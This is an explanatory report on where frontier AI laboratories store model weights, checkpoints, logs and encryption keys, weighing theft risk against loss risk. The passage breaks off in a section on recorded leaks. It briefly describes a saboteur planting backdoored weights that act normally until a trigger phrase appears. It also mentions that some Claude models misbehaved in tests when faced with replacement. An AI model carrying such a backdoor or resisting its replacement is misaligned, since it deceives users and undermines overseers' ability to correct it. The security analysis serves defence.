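# Central and distributed storage of model weights, checkpoints and logs at frontier AI laboratories

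## What does a frontier laboratory store, and what do "central" and "distributed" mean?

A frontier AI laboratory, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, trains models at least as capable as any that exist. Besides source code and training data, it holds three kinds of sensitive data: its models' weights, the checkpoints it saves during training, and logs of what its systems and staff did. It also holds the encryption keys that protect all three. It can keep each of these in a few centrally managed places, copy it to many places, or split it so that no one place holds the whole. The choice affects how hard the data is to steal and how well the laboratory recovers from a fire, a mistake or an intrusion. An arrangement that suits the weights may not suit the logs.

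### Weights and checkpoints

Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, uses the word in *Securing AI Model Weights* for every learnable parameter of a model. Laboratories keep weights as very large matrices, mostly in data centres, although Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting such centres, that some were still on researchers' own laptops. At two bytes per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 TB, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Moving 2 TB over a network is slow and conspicuous, however, so RAND counts the size of frontier models as a help to the defender.

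*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, lists several kinds of system that need direct access to the weights: those for training, inference (running the model to produce answers), fine-tuning (further training for a purpose) and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings). Few people need to read the weight file, since most uses can go through an interface that returns the model's answers without releasing the weights.

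A thief who has stolen a model's weights needs little else to use them. According to RAND, he needs enough computing power to run the model, and he needs its architecture, which he might be able to work out from the structure of the weights. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), while training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), compares stolen weights with stolen research ideas. The ideas may be worth more in the long run, but only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to act on them, whereas a weight file gives its holder "immediate, deployable capability". Thiergart points out that the thief can also train away the model's safety restrictions.

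A saboteur wants write access rather than a copy. They could replace the weights with a version that behaves normally until a chosen phrase appears in the input, and the laboratory would then serve that version to its users and researchers. An accident does the least harm of the three as long as a second copy exists. If someone deletes the only copy, the laboratory must go back to a checkpoint or pay to train the model again.

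A checkpoint is a saved state of a training run from which training can resume. It contains the weights and usually the optimizer state, the extra numbers that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, a system for saving checkpoints, give the usual accounting for Adam, a widely used training algorithm. Each parameter needs:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight used in computation
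- 4 bytes for a more precise 32-bit master copy of the same weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages of past updates, at 4 bytes each

That makes 14 bytes per parameter, so a full checkpoint of the trillion-parameter model takes up about 14 TB, seven times the size of the weights alone. *LLMTailor* (2026) gives the same factor of seven as a minimum, and explains that engineers store the running averages because a run resumed without them can have large spikes or noisy updates.

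The figure of 14 bytes assumes one common training recipe. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), an engineering study of training by trial and error, reports a full checkpoint of 923 GB, only about four times the size of the export used for serving and evaluation, which was about 225 GB. The study used Muon, an algorithm that keeps one running average per weight instead of two, and left the 16-bit copy out of the full checkpoint. A laboratory with a different recipe could therefore have checkpoints well below 14 TB, but they would still be several times larger than its finished weights.

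The training cluster is the main user of checkpoints. Han and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3, whose training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. After each interruption, the run has to restart from a checkpoint. Researchers also use older checkpoints to compare stages of training or to start new experiments from them.

A full checkpoint is at least as useful to a thief as the weights, since it contains them and also lets him resume training where the laboratory stopped. A checkpoint from early in the run is much less useful, because the model has not yet learned much. If a saboteur alters a checkpoint, the change carries into everything trained from it. After an accident, the amount of work lost depends on the age of the most recent surviving checkpoint. In *FlashNext-RL*, the engineers saved every 15 steps, at an average of 22.4 minutes a step,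 so a crash just before a save would lose about five and a half hours of work. They wrote the full checkpoint to a drive inside the training machine, which took only about 70 seconds, but the checkpoint would be lost if the machine had to be replaced.

### Logs

Logs are time-stamped records, and a laboratory keeps at least three sorts with different readers.

Training logs record the error rate at each step of a run, the settings, the batches of data and the machines that failed. Researchers and engineers use them to diagnose problems and repeat results. A competitor could use them to learn how the laboratory trains its models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find this kind of know-how much harder to contain than weights, because it spreads through code, documents and conversation. Someone who falsified the logs could make researchers look for a fault that doesn't exist.

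Logs of model use record the inputs that users and staff give a model and the outputs it produces, including the actions of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). Teams that look for misuse need these logs, as does anyone investigating what an agent did. The logs may contain customers' secrets. They also hold large numbers of the model's outputs, which Thiergart and colleagues list as critical assets because a rival could use them to distil the model (train another model to imitate it).

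Access logs record who read, copied, changed or deleted what, and when. The security team needs them to detect an intrusion and then determine how far it went. An intruder therefore has a motive to edit the logs. If he succeeds, or if a disk failure destroys them, the laboratory may never learn whether the weights were stolen.

Weights have a fixed size once training ends, but logs keep growing, at a rate that depends on what the laboratory records. One training batch in *FlashNext-RL* contained 1,024 attempts by an agent at programming tasks, about 39 million tokens in all. At roughly four bytes per token, the text would take up about 160 MB, which is easy to copy to several places. The batch also included a record of which parts of the model had handled each token. This record took up 960 bytes per token, or about 37 GB, more than two hundred times as much as the text.

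### Encryption at rest

Encryption at rest means that the laboratory stores a file in scrambled form and keeps the key elsewhere, usually in a key management system, a service that creates, stores and releases keys. A program that needs the weights requests the key from this service and can decrypt the file only after the service has checked its permissions. This protects the weights if someone steals the disk, but not if an intruder takes over an account that has permission to request the key.

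Encryption reduces what a laboratory must keep secret from terabytes of data to a key, typically 32 bytes long, which is much easier to lock away but also much easier to smuggle out. It does not protect a model while it is running, because a chip has to compute on unencrypted numbers. Thiergart and colleagues propose decrypting the data only inside the accelerator, the specialised chip that does the computing, and having the chip encrypt it again before the host machine can access it. If a laboratory encrypts every copy of a model under one key and then loses that key, all the copies become useless. RAND accepts this risk at the top level of its scale, where its benchmark rules out any back-up method of retrieving keys.

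### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort these harms by which of three properties they violate. Data has confidentiality if only people and programs with permission can read it. It has integrity if nobody has changed it without permission. It has availability if those with permission can get it when they need it. The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues sets all three as objectives, while RAND chose to limit its 2024 study to theft, leaving out integrity and availability.

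The ranking of these properties depends on which harms the laboratory could undo. For weights, confidentiality comes first, because a laboratory cannot take back a copy that someone else holds. It can replace a lost copy with another, and it can detect tampering by checking the file against a separately stored fingerprint (a short number computed from the file).

Checkpoints exist so that training state is available when it is needed. Engineers care about this during a run because a checkpoint that takes a day to fetch wastes a day of very expensive hardware. Integrity matters almost as much, since damage in a checkpoint passes into all later training. But a late checkpoint should also be kept at least as confidential as the weights inside it. This makes checkpoints hard to store securely, because the laboratory wants several copies close to the machines, and each copy contains the weights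 it most wants to protect from theft.

Access logs need integrity most, because an outsider who alters them can hide a theft of the weights. An outsider who only reads them does less harm, but still learns something about the staff and the systems. Logs of model use need confidentiality almost as much as integrity, because they contain customers' material.

### Attackers and security levels

How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. RAND sorts attacks into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matches each with a security level, SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions, which in short are:

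- SL1 is for amateurs: one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000.
- SL2 is for professional opportunists: one capable person, several weeks and up to $10,000.
- SL3 is for criminal syndicates, with ten experienced people, several months and up to $1 million, and also for insiders, who have less money but already have access.
- SL4 is for the standard operations of leading state agencies: 100 people, a year and up to $10 million, with the state's legal cover and infrastructure behind them.
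- SL5 is for the top-priority operations of the most capable states: 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion, with expertise years ahead of anything public.

Each step multiplies the attacker's budget by ten or a hundred, so the gap between SL3 and SL5 is much larger than you would guess from the numbering. An SL4 system is described as one that "can likely thwart" most attacks in its category, and an SL5 system only as one that could plausibly be claimed to do so. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet build an SL5 system. Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the draft SL5 standard, guessed in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. This is one informed person's estimate, and it is well over a year old.

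RAND designed the scale around theft, so a high level does not guarantee that the data would survive a fire or a careless deletion. A laboratory could in principle meet every SL4 requirement and still keep its only copy of a model in a single room.

### What "distributed" can mean

People use "distributed" for at least four arrangements, including replicas, shards and shares. Replicas are full, usable copies that the laboratory keeps in several places. Shards are pieces of a file, each stored on a different machine, often within one site. Training systems routinely store files this way. Han and colleagues, for example, describe a checkpoint as a set of pieces, one from each processor, with no single file that contains the whole. Anyone who reads a shard sees that part of the file. Shares are produced by a mathematical technique called secret sharing, and anyone who has fewer than a set number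 of them learns nothing about the file's contents.

For the 2 TB model, and leaving encryption at rest aside, they compare like this:

| Arrangement | Total storage | An intruder in one place gets | Losing one place costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three replicas | 6 TB | The whole model | The time to make a new copy |
| Eight shards | 2 TB | One eighth of the weights | A working model, unless there is another copy |
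| Three shares, any two of which suffice | 6 TB | Nothing | The time to make a new share |

(The shares take 6 TB because in the classic form of secret sharing each share is as large as the secret.)

In the fourth sense, data is distributed if it lies in two or more administrative domains, so that nobody who controls only one domain can reach all the data. An administrative domain is all the systems that one set of administrators, accounts and keys can control. Two data centres a thousand miles apart belong to the same domain if the same login gives control of both.

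Location and control are therefore independent. Suppose a laboratory keeps replicas of its weights at ten sites and manages all ten from one administrator account. The weights would survive a fire, a flood or any other failure at a single site. But someone who stole the account's credentials could copy the weights from the site with the weakest monitoring and then delete all ten replicas. A faulty clean-up script running under the same account could also delete them all by mistake. The replicas are distributed by location, but their custody, the power to read, copy, move or delete the data, is completely central.

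Storage can be central in location but distributed in control. Suppose the laboratory keeps one encrypted copy in one building and divides the key among itself, its cloud provider and an outside trustee, so that any two of them can unlock the file together but none can alone. A thief who steals an account at one of the three can't unlock the model. But a fire in the building would destroy the only copy, and if no two of the parties will cooperate, the laboratory can't unlock its own model.

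Real designs mix central and distributed storage. Under the draft standard of Thiergart and colleagues, a laboratory's protected network may span facilities in several cities, but each weight enclave must sit within a single facility. A weight enclave is the isolated part of the network that holds the weights and the systems working directly on them. Two people must approve critical operations on the most sensitive models. RAND's advice to "centralize all copies of weights" means keeping them on a limited number of systems, each with access controls and monitoring, and several of those systems could be in different buildings.

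## Why do weights and checkpoints end up in many places?

A laboratory's routine work makes it hard to keep weights on only a few systems. Training, research and serving all run faster when the weights are stored nearby, and all of them leave copies behind. This section counts those copies by following the trillion-parameter model, with 2 TB of weights and 14 TB checkpoints, from training to retirement.

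### Checkpoints during training

To save a checkpoint, thousands of accelerators each write their part of it at the same step of the run. They save the weights, the optimizer state and smaller items such as random number generator seeds, which *MoFa* (2025), a study of predicting training speed, counts as part of the full state. The machines depend on one another at every step, so one broken accelerator can stop the whole run.

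How often should the laboratory save? If it saves too often, the machines spend their time on saving. If it saves too seldom, each failure destroys hours of work. Engineers use a rule known as Young's formula to find the best interval. Let δ be the time that one save holds up training, T the interval between saves, and M the mean time between failures. Saving takes up a fraction δ/T of the run. A failure can come at any point in the interval, so on average it destroys half an interval of work, T/2. Since failures come once every M, this loss takes up a fraction T/(2M). The total is

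cost = δ/T + T/(2M)

The cost is lowest where its derivative with respect to T is zero, which means δ/T² = 1/(2M), and therefore

T = √(2δM)

At this interval, the laboratory loses as much time to saving as to repeated work.

Suppose a save takes 30 seconds and the cluster fails every 3 hours, or 10,800 seconds. Then T is the square root of 2 × 30 × 10,800, or 805 seconds, which is about 13 minutes. That makes 107 checkpoints a day. At 14 TB each, the cluster would write 1.5 PB (1,500 TB) a day, about 750 times the size of the finished weights. This data would accumulate unless the laboratory deleted some of the checkpoints.

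The time between failures depends mostly on the size of the cluster. Three hours was the figure for Meta's Llama 3, an older run on 16,384 accelerators. *Checkmate* (2025), a paper on saving training state without pauses, gives the same record as 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ failures per accelerator-hour. At that rate a single accelerator would run for nearly six years between failures, but a cluster of 100,000 would have a failure every half hour. With the save time held at 30 seconds, the formula gives:

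| Failure every | Best interval | Checkpoints a day | Data written a day | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 hours | 58 minutes | 25 | 0.35 PB | 1.7% |
| 3 hours | 13 minutes | 107 | 1.5 PB | 7.5% |
| 30 minutes | 5.5 minutes | 263 | 3.7 PB | 18% |

The 56-hour figure comes from *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026), a report on 55 days of training in late 2025 on a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 accelerators. Lablup makes software for running such clusters. The cluster is small by frontier standards, but the measurements are detailed. The model, Solar Open, had 102 billion parameters. Each save wrote about 1.3 TB, or 12.7 bytes per parameter, and took 18 to 32 seconds.

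For most of that time the team saved every 2 hours and 13 minutes, about three times the best interval. By the formula, this wasted only 2.2% of the run, compared with a minimum of about 1.3%. If a frontier laboratory had a failure every 3 hours and each save took 30 seconds, tripling the best interval to 40 minutes would raise the loss from 7.5% to 12.4%, which is a great deal of money on a cluster of that size. Owners of large clusters therefore have reason to save checkpoints often.

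The formula is only a guide, because it assumes that failures are equally likely at any moment and leaves out the time needed to restart. Lablup found that operators sometimes stopped a run just after a save, when there was little work to lose. An abnormal end lost about an hour of work on average, and loading the checkpoint and training data to restart took another 33 minutes.

### Tiers and retention rules

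A 30-second save is optimistic for 14 TB, because the machines would have to write about 470 GB a second. The shared store in Lablup's report had a maximum of 250 GB a second and averaged 40 GB a second during saves. At that average, saving 14 TB would take nearly six minutes. *FFTrainer* (2025), a study of faster recovery, attributes such delays partly to the network that leads to the store, which is often slower than the one that connects the accelerators.

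Engineers get around this with tiered checkpointing. The machines first copy the training state to somewhere near and fast, training continues, and slower copies follow in the background. There are usually three tiers:

- **Main memory.** Each machine copies its part of the state out of its accelerators into its own main memory, and often into a neighbour's as well. This takes seconds. The copy survives a crashed program, and the neighbour's copy survives the loss of one machine, but a power cut erases both.
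- **Local disk.** A drive inside each machine keeps its contents through a power cut. If the machine itself breaks, that part of the checkpoint is out of reach.
- **Shared store.** A separate storage system collects the parts from all the machines. It survives the loss of a whole rack, and it is the slowest of the three to write and to read.

Google used a version of this for PaLM, a 2022 model. Its engineers took a snapshot in memory every ten minutes and made full saves at set intervals, according to *GoCkpt* (2025), another study of checkpointing. Han and colleagues tested recovery from software, machine and rack failures separately, since each requires a different tier. In one test on a 20-billion-parameter model, recovery from a software failure took 8.8 seconds, with 4.5 spent loading the checkpoint and 4.3 redoing the lost steps. The half-hour restarts on the Solar Open cluster were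 much slower, but they included loading training data, and the model was five times as large.

Tiers increase the number of copies in two ways. First, two to four copies of the same checkpoint exist until the machines overwrite those in the faster tiers. Second, a quick save lowers δ, which shortens the best interval between saves. If the pause fell from 30 seconds to 3, with a failure still coming every 3 hours, the best interval would be about 4 minutes, or about 340 saves a day. Each save would hold a complete model, though most would stay in memory for only minutes.

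*Checkmate* replaces periodic saves with continuous ones by copying the gradients (the corrections that training computes at each step) over the network as the run produces them. In simulations, it saved sixteen times as many accelerator-hours on a cluster four times as large, because a larger cluster fails more often and each failure leaves more machines idle. The largest laboratories therefore have the most to gain from keeping a second, constantly updated copy of the training state.

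A retention rule sets which checkpoints the laboratory keeps. The laboratory might keep the three latest in full, for recovery, plus one from each day for research. Over a 90-day run, these would take up about 1.3 PB, compared with 135 PB for every checkpoint. Removing the optimizer state from the daily checkpoints would reduce them to 2 TB each, or 180 TB for the whole run. However, the laboratory would still have 90 sets of weights to store, and those from the last weeks would be nearly as capable as the finished model.

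The Solar Open team seems to have kept most of its checkpoints. Its cluster saved 523 of them in 55 days, totaling about 680 TB, and the shared store grew by about 510 TB, mostly from checkpoints, according to Lablup. The report also contains evidence of unplanned copies. After some restarts, machines loaded more data than they had fetched from the store, because parts of what they had read in an earlier session were still in memory. A laboratory that counts only the files in its store will miss such copies.

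### Training across several sites

A run that needs more power than one building can supply may have to spread over several sites. Inside a cluster, the machines combine their gradients after every step. *Checkmate* assumes that each step takes 4.58 seconds in a run like Llama 3's. At that pace, and at two bytes per parameter, the trillion-parameter model would produce 2 TB of gradients per step, and a second site would need a link of about 3.5 terabits a second to receive them all.

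Training sites can communicate much less if each one trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the data and the results are merged at longer intervals. Every site then has a complete set of weights, and its own checkpoints if it needs to recover quickly. Engineers could instead give each site only some of the model's layers, so that no site holds the whole model in its accelerators. The sites would then have to wait for one another at every step, and a checkpoint that collected all the parts in one store would still contain the full model. A laboratory that moves an unfinished run to a new data centre also has to send a full checkpoint there, and may leave the old one behind. Some security standards limit such transfers.

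### Research and outside evaluation

Hardly anyone uses the raw model that a training run produces. Teams fine-tune it to follow instructions, write code or refuse dangerous requests. If they change all of its weights, each attempt produces a new file as large as the original. Researchers compare these versions and prefer to have the files next to the machines they work on.

Laboratories publish almost nothing about how many research copies they hold, so any number is a guess. If ten teams each kept five versions of the model, they would have 50 files totaling 100 TB, less than a tenth of what the training run could write in one day. Storing this much is so cheap that nobody has a financial reason to delete extra copies. Much of the copying is avoidable. A researcher who studies the model's internal workings has to read the numbers the model computes while it runs, but several teams can do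 this on one shared copy.

Outside evaluators, who test a model for dangerous abilities before or after its release, usually do not need a copy of the weights. The laboratory gives them access through an interface, if necessary to a version with its safeguards switched off. An evaluator needs more access to fine-tune the model or examine its internal computations, but it can do this work on the laboratory's machines if the laboratory allows it. The laboratory has to hand over the weights only if the evaluator cannot send its test material outside its own organization, as with classified questions, or refuses to let the laboratory watch the tests.

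### Serving from several clouds

Serving creates more working copies than any other stage. Each group of machines loads the weights into its accelerators' memory when the service starts and keeps them there for as long as the service runs. A B200 has 192 GB of memory, so a 2 TB model needs at least 11 of them, and in practice two machines with eight each. The remaining memory holds the conversations in progress. A laboratory that served the model on 16,000 accelerators would have 1,000 full copies running at once, in addition to the files the machines loaded them from.

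Many of the machines that hold model weights belong to cloud companies. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a proposal for disguising weights in accelerator memory, describes weights in training as constantly changing and kept within a few tightly managed clusters. For serving, it describes laboratories copying a fixed set of weights to rented machines in many data centres, where the laboratory controls the software and the cloud company owns the hardware. This is accurate for serving but oversimplifies training. The weights in the accelerators change at every step, but the checkpoints saved from them can stay in storage for months.

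Until April 2026, Microsoft's cloud, Azure, had exclusive rights to resell OpenAI's models, The Next Web reported. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which Azure remains its primary cloud and normally gets new products first, but OpenAI may serve all its products from any cloud. Amazon's cloud, AWS, offered GPT-5.4 in preview the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026). On 21 October, OpenAI announced that its models were coming to Google Cloud too. Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026) describes a private preview of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna for selected business customers.

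Three large clouds thus offer OpenAI's models, up from one six months earlier. OpenAI also has large contracts with Oracle for computing capacity, but these do not show that Oracle's machines serve its models, since a laboratory can use the same machines for training. EconoTimes' *Google Cloud Adds Three OpenAI Models in Private Preview* (2026) mentions that Anthropic's models are also available on Google Cloud. Google therefore offers models from two other laboratories alongside its own competing Gemini models.

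AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) that it would route requests for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models across several of its regions, each a group of data centres in one part of the world. Customers can keep their requests within a geography such as the United States, or let AWS use any commercial region where the model is available. A region can answer only if it has a running copy of the model, so the weights must be in more than one region. This is better evidence than a listing in a cloud's catalogue, which does not prove that the weights are on that cloud's machines, because the cloud could pass requests on to the laboratory.

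Commercial incentives also spread the weights to more places. AWS charges less per token if a customer accepts any region, since it can then use whatever capacity is free. Some customers have to keep their data within one country or continent, and the laboratory can serve them only by putting a copy of the weights there. Each copy adds some risk of theft. Help Net Security reports that Google plans to add confidential computing to its service. This hardware feature keeps the cloud company's own software from accessing the memory in which a model runs. Jain and colleagues write that it increases delay by about 10 to 20% and that most serving today goes without it.

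Contracts can also give a partner rights to a model that last long after its release. According to OpenAI, Microsoft's licence to its models and products runs through 2032, although it is no longer exclusive. While the licence lasts, OpenAI may not be free to withdraw every copy it has placed with Microsoft, though the licence does not by itself show where any file is stored.

### Delivery to a classified network

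Some customers cannot use a commercial cloud. *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* announced that OpenAI would work with Microsoft to install one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Los Alamos designs and maintains nuclear weapons, and its computers have no connection to the internet, so OpenAI could not serve the model from outside.

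*What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), an article in Vox, reports that in May 2025 an OpenAI representative, accompanied by armed guards, brought the weights of o3 to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases. o3 was then OpenAI's latest reasoning model. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that the Venado supercomputer was running o3 as a shared resource for its own researchers and those at two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

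The two accounts differ slightly on when Venado moved to a classified network. Los Alamos wrote that it happened "earlier this year", and Vox puts it in August, three months after the delivery. The move cut off several unclassified research projects. If Vox is right, the weights were already on the machine when it switched from general science to the weapons programme. Either way, once the machine is on a classified network, OpenAI presumably cannot monitor, update or delete the copy there without the government's cooperation, and Los Alamos staff control access to it.

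The case also shows that a laboratory can deliver weights without sending them over any network. Transporting them physically is slow and requires guards, but it leaves no copies on machines along the way. This suits a customer who needs one copy that rarely changes, but it would hardly be practical for a commercial service that replaces its models every few months in dozens of data centres.

### After retirement

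A laboratory eventually stops serving a model, because each model in service takes up machines and staff time. It can then delete the weights from its serving machines and ask its cloud partners to do the same. In our example, this would leave only a handful of files out of over a thousand working copies, and the laboratory could in principle delete those too.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. With the weights, it can bring a model back later. Anthropic's reasons include that some users value particular models and that researchers can learn from comparing old models with new ones. In tests, some Claude models had also misbehaved when faced with replacement, and the company thinks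 it possible, though speculative, that models have interests of their own. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

Anthropic's promise covers only finished weights, so the company can still delete checkpoints and optimizer states. The promise also doesn't specify how many copies the company must keep or where. A single offline copy of each model would satisfy it as long as that copy survived, though a careful company would want a backup.

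Anthropic calls the commitment "small and low-cost", which is clearly right for storage, since twenty retired models of 2 TB each would fit on a few dozen ordinary drives. Guarding them is the larger task. Without the promise, the company could delete an old model to end the risk that someone steals it. Now it has to protect every released model for decades, including models whose safeguards predate the attacks they may face. If it encrypts them, it has to preserve the keys for just as long.

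## How does the number of copies change the risk of theft and of loss?

Each extra copy of a model gives a thief another target, but it also gives the laboratory another chance of keeping the model after an accident. To compare these effects, suppose a laboratory keeps n replicas. In any one year, a thief copies each replica with probability p, and an accident or attack destroys each with probability q. Assume that these events are independent across replicas.

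A thief needs only one replica. He fails at one site with probability 1 − p and at all of them with probability (1 − p)^n, so

chance of theft = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The laboratory loses the model only if every replica goes, so

chance of loss = q^n

With p at 2% and q at 5%, which are illustrative figures and not measurements, the results are:

| Copies | Chance of theft | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
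| 1 | 2.0% | 5% |
| 2 | 4.0% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 0.0125% |
| 10 | 18.3% | About 1 in 10 trillion |

A second copy cuts the chance of loss by 4.75 percentage points and adds 1.96 points to the chance of theft. A third copy adds nearly as much risk of theft but cuts the chance of loss by only 0.24 points. With these inputs, a second copy is worth having unless theft would be more than 2.4 times as bad as loss, but a third is worth having only if loss would be at least eight times as bad as theft.

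For finished weights, theft is probably much worse than loss, since a laboratory that loses them can usually go back to a checkpoint. Even a second copy might then be a mistake if it were as exposed as the first. But a second copy kept offline in a vault, with a 0.2% yearly chance of theft, is worth having unless theft would be more than 24 times as bad as loss.

Keeping a copy for longer raises the risk of theft in the same way as keeping more copies. One copy kept for ten years has the same 18.3% chance of theft as ten copies kept for one year, which matters to a company like Anthropic that has promised to keep its retired models indefinitely. The risk of loss over time depends on whether failed copies are replaced. If the laboratory checks its three copies every year and replaces any that have failed, it has about a 0.12% chance of losing the model within ten years. If nobody checks, each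 copy has a 40% chance of failing in that time, and the chance that all three fail is 6.5%.

### What to count as a copy

It makes more sense for n to be the number of places a thief would have to attack separately than the number of running copies. The 1,000 running copies in the earlier serving example sit in a limited number of data centres, and all the machines in one data centre share the same guards, accounts and software. Setting n to 1,000 in the formula therefore gives the misleading result that theft is practically certain.

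The risk of theft also depends on how many people can read the weights. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, a leader of RAND's study of weight security, gives the example of a company that lets 50 employees read the weights and is 98% sure that each of them would never leak them. The chance that none of them does is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of a leak is about 64%. Nevo doubts that any chief executive has 50 employees they could trust that much, since someone might bribe or blackmail an employee. Merging ten stores into one therefore does little to reduce the risk from insiders if the staff of all ten get access to the merged store.

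### Shared causes

Replicas are rarely independent. Suppose that a tenth of the destruction risk comes from a cause that reaches every copy at once, such as a single administrator account or a flaw in the storage software. Of the 5%, 0.5 points are then shared, and 4.5 points remain separate for each copy. With three copies,

chance of loss = 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.045³ ≈ 0.51%

This is about forty times the 0.0125% that the independent model gives. Adding copies hardly helps. The chance of loss is still 0.50% with ten, because the shared cause destroys all of them. If the laboratory reduced the shared part from a tenth of the risk to a hundredth, the chance of loss with three copies would fall to about 0.06%. Once the laboratory has two or three copies, it therefore gains more by putting one of them under different administrators and software than by adding sites.

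There are probably many causes of this kind at AI laboratories. Nevo says that the firmware (built-in software) of accelerators is usually unaudited, and that common tools for training and monitoring models depend on huge amounts of other people's code. If a laboratory runs the same tools at every site, any flaw in them will be present at all of its sites.

If ten sites had exactly the same weaknesses, every attack would work on all of them or on none. The chance of theft would then be 2%, the same as for one site, instead of the 18.3% for ten different sites. In practice the risk could be higher than 2%, because a thief who finds a shared flaw can use it at the site with the worst monitoring. If the sites hold different models, he can steal them all. If the laboratory has split a model so that a thief must break into several sites, a shared flaw removes most of that protection.

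The SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, shows how one flaw can affect many organisations. SolarWinds makes software for managing company networks. According to Nevo, a group sponsored by Russia's foreign intelligence service tampered with the system that assembled the software, and SolarWinds then sent out the altered version as an ordinary update. About 18,000 organisations installed it. The attackers chose more than 200 of these for closer attention, including Microsoft and several US government departments, and had about 14 months of undetected access. Using the same software also helped the defenders, but only after a security company had noticed the intrusion in some networks. Investigators then knew what to look for and found it in many others.

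### The case for few copies

Some copies are much easier to steal than others, although the calculations so far have given every copy the same chance of theft. Suppose a laboratory has two well-guarded copies, each with a 0.1% chance of theft, and a third on a partner's machines with a 5% chance. The chance that at least one is stolen is 5.2%. If the laboratory spends heavily to halve the risk at its own two sites, the total falls to 5.1%. If it removes the partner's copy instead, the total falls to 0.2%. Nevo describes security as "roughly a weakest link kind of game", and he draws a lesson from SolarWinds that any organisation with access to a company's systems needs security as good as the company's own.

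Money is another reason for keeping few copies. Suppose the chance of theft at a site is inversely proportional to what the laboratory spends on guarding it. If the budget for one site has to cover three, each site gets a third, and its risk rises from 2% to 6%. The chance that a thief gets at least one copy is then 16.9%, instead of 5.9% if every site had the full budget. Real costs don't follow such a neat rule, but guards, audits and isolated networks cost money at each site.

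A laboratory that concentrates its spending can put several barriers in a thief's way. If he has a 14% chance of getting past each of two independent barriers, he gets past both about 2% of the time. A third barrier of the same strength reduces this to 0.27%. However, barriers can fail together, just as replicas can. Nevo expects the best state attackers to have dozens or hundreds of zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not yet know about. A third barrier adds much less protection against an attacker who has a zero-day ready for every barrier.

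The main argument for keeping few copies is that theft is irreversible, whereas a laboratory can replace a destroyed replica. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, a thief could redistribute an unrestricted version of the model at scale. Deleting the laboratory's own copies would not stop this.

Stolen models go out of date, and Nevo accepts that this limits their value in a contest between countries, though he thinks a theft could still give the thief years of advantage. He worries more about misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after the laboratory has released a better one. On this view, a laboratory should decide how many copies of an old model to keep based on what the model can do, regardless of how far it lags behind the newest one.

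A laboratory still needs more than one machine to serve millions of users. The argument for fewer copies applies most directly to those that nobody needs for daily work, such as research versions that a team has finished with. For serving, it supports using fewer data centres and refusing partners with weak security. RAND advises keeping weights on a limited number of systems for the same reason.

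### The case against a single store

If a laboratory puts every model in one store, a thief who breaks in can take them all. The usual answer is to separate the stores by model, so that each model has few copies but no store holds more than one model. Suppose a laboratory has ten models and each store has a 2% yearly chance of a successful break-in, independent of the others:

| | One store for ten models | Ten stores, one model each |
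|---|---|---|
| Thief gets at least one model | 2% | 18.3% |
| Thief gets all ten | 2% | Close to zero |
| Thief gets the newest model | 2% | 2% |
| Average number of models stolen in a year | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Storing the ten models separately instead of together leaves the average number stolen unchanged, but it replaces a small chance that all are stolen with a larger chance that some are. Which arrangement is better depends on the harm the laboratory fears. If any one of the models could help someone build a weapon, the first theft does most of the damage, so a single store is safer. If a thief would gain much more from the whole set, for example by comparing successive models to learn how the laboratory improved them, separate stores are safer. If only the newest model matters, the two arrangements are equally safe by default, but separate stores let the laboratory spend most of its security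 budget on protecting that model.

The single store may also be a more attractive target. If attackers tried harder because all ten models were in one place, and this doubled the chance of a break-in from 2% to 4%, the average number of stolen models would also double. This effect is probably weaker for the most capable states, which would try hard to steal the newest model wherever it was stored.

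Separation works better against insiders. If 50 researchers can all read every model, and each has a 2% chance of leaking what they can read, each model has about a 64% chance of leaking. If the researchers are split into five teams of ten, and each team can read only two models that no other team can read, each model's chance of leaking falls to about 18%. The chance that at least one model leaks is still 64%, but no single person can leak more than two.

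This works only if the stores belong to separate administrative domains, though they can share a building to reduce the cost of guards.

### Leaks and thefts on record

Two well-known models have leaked in full, both after their makers had shared them with outsiders. The first was Meta's original LLaMA, which was at or near the frontier when it came out in 2023. Nevo says Meta was giving the weights to almost anyone who asked politely and intended to make them public anyway. As he understands it, someone who had received the weights published them.

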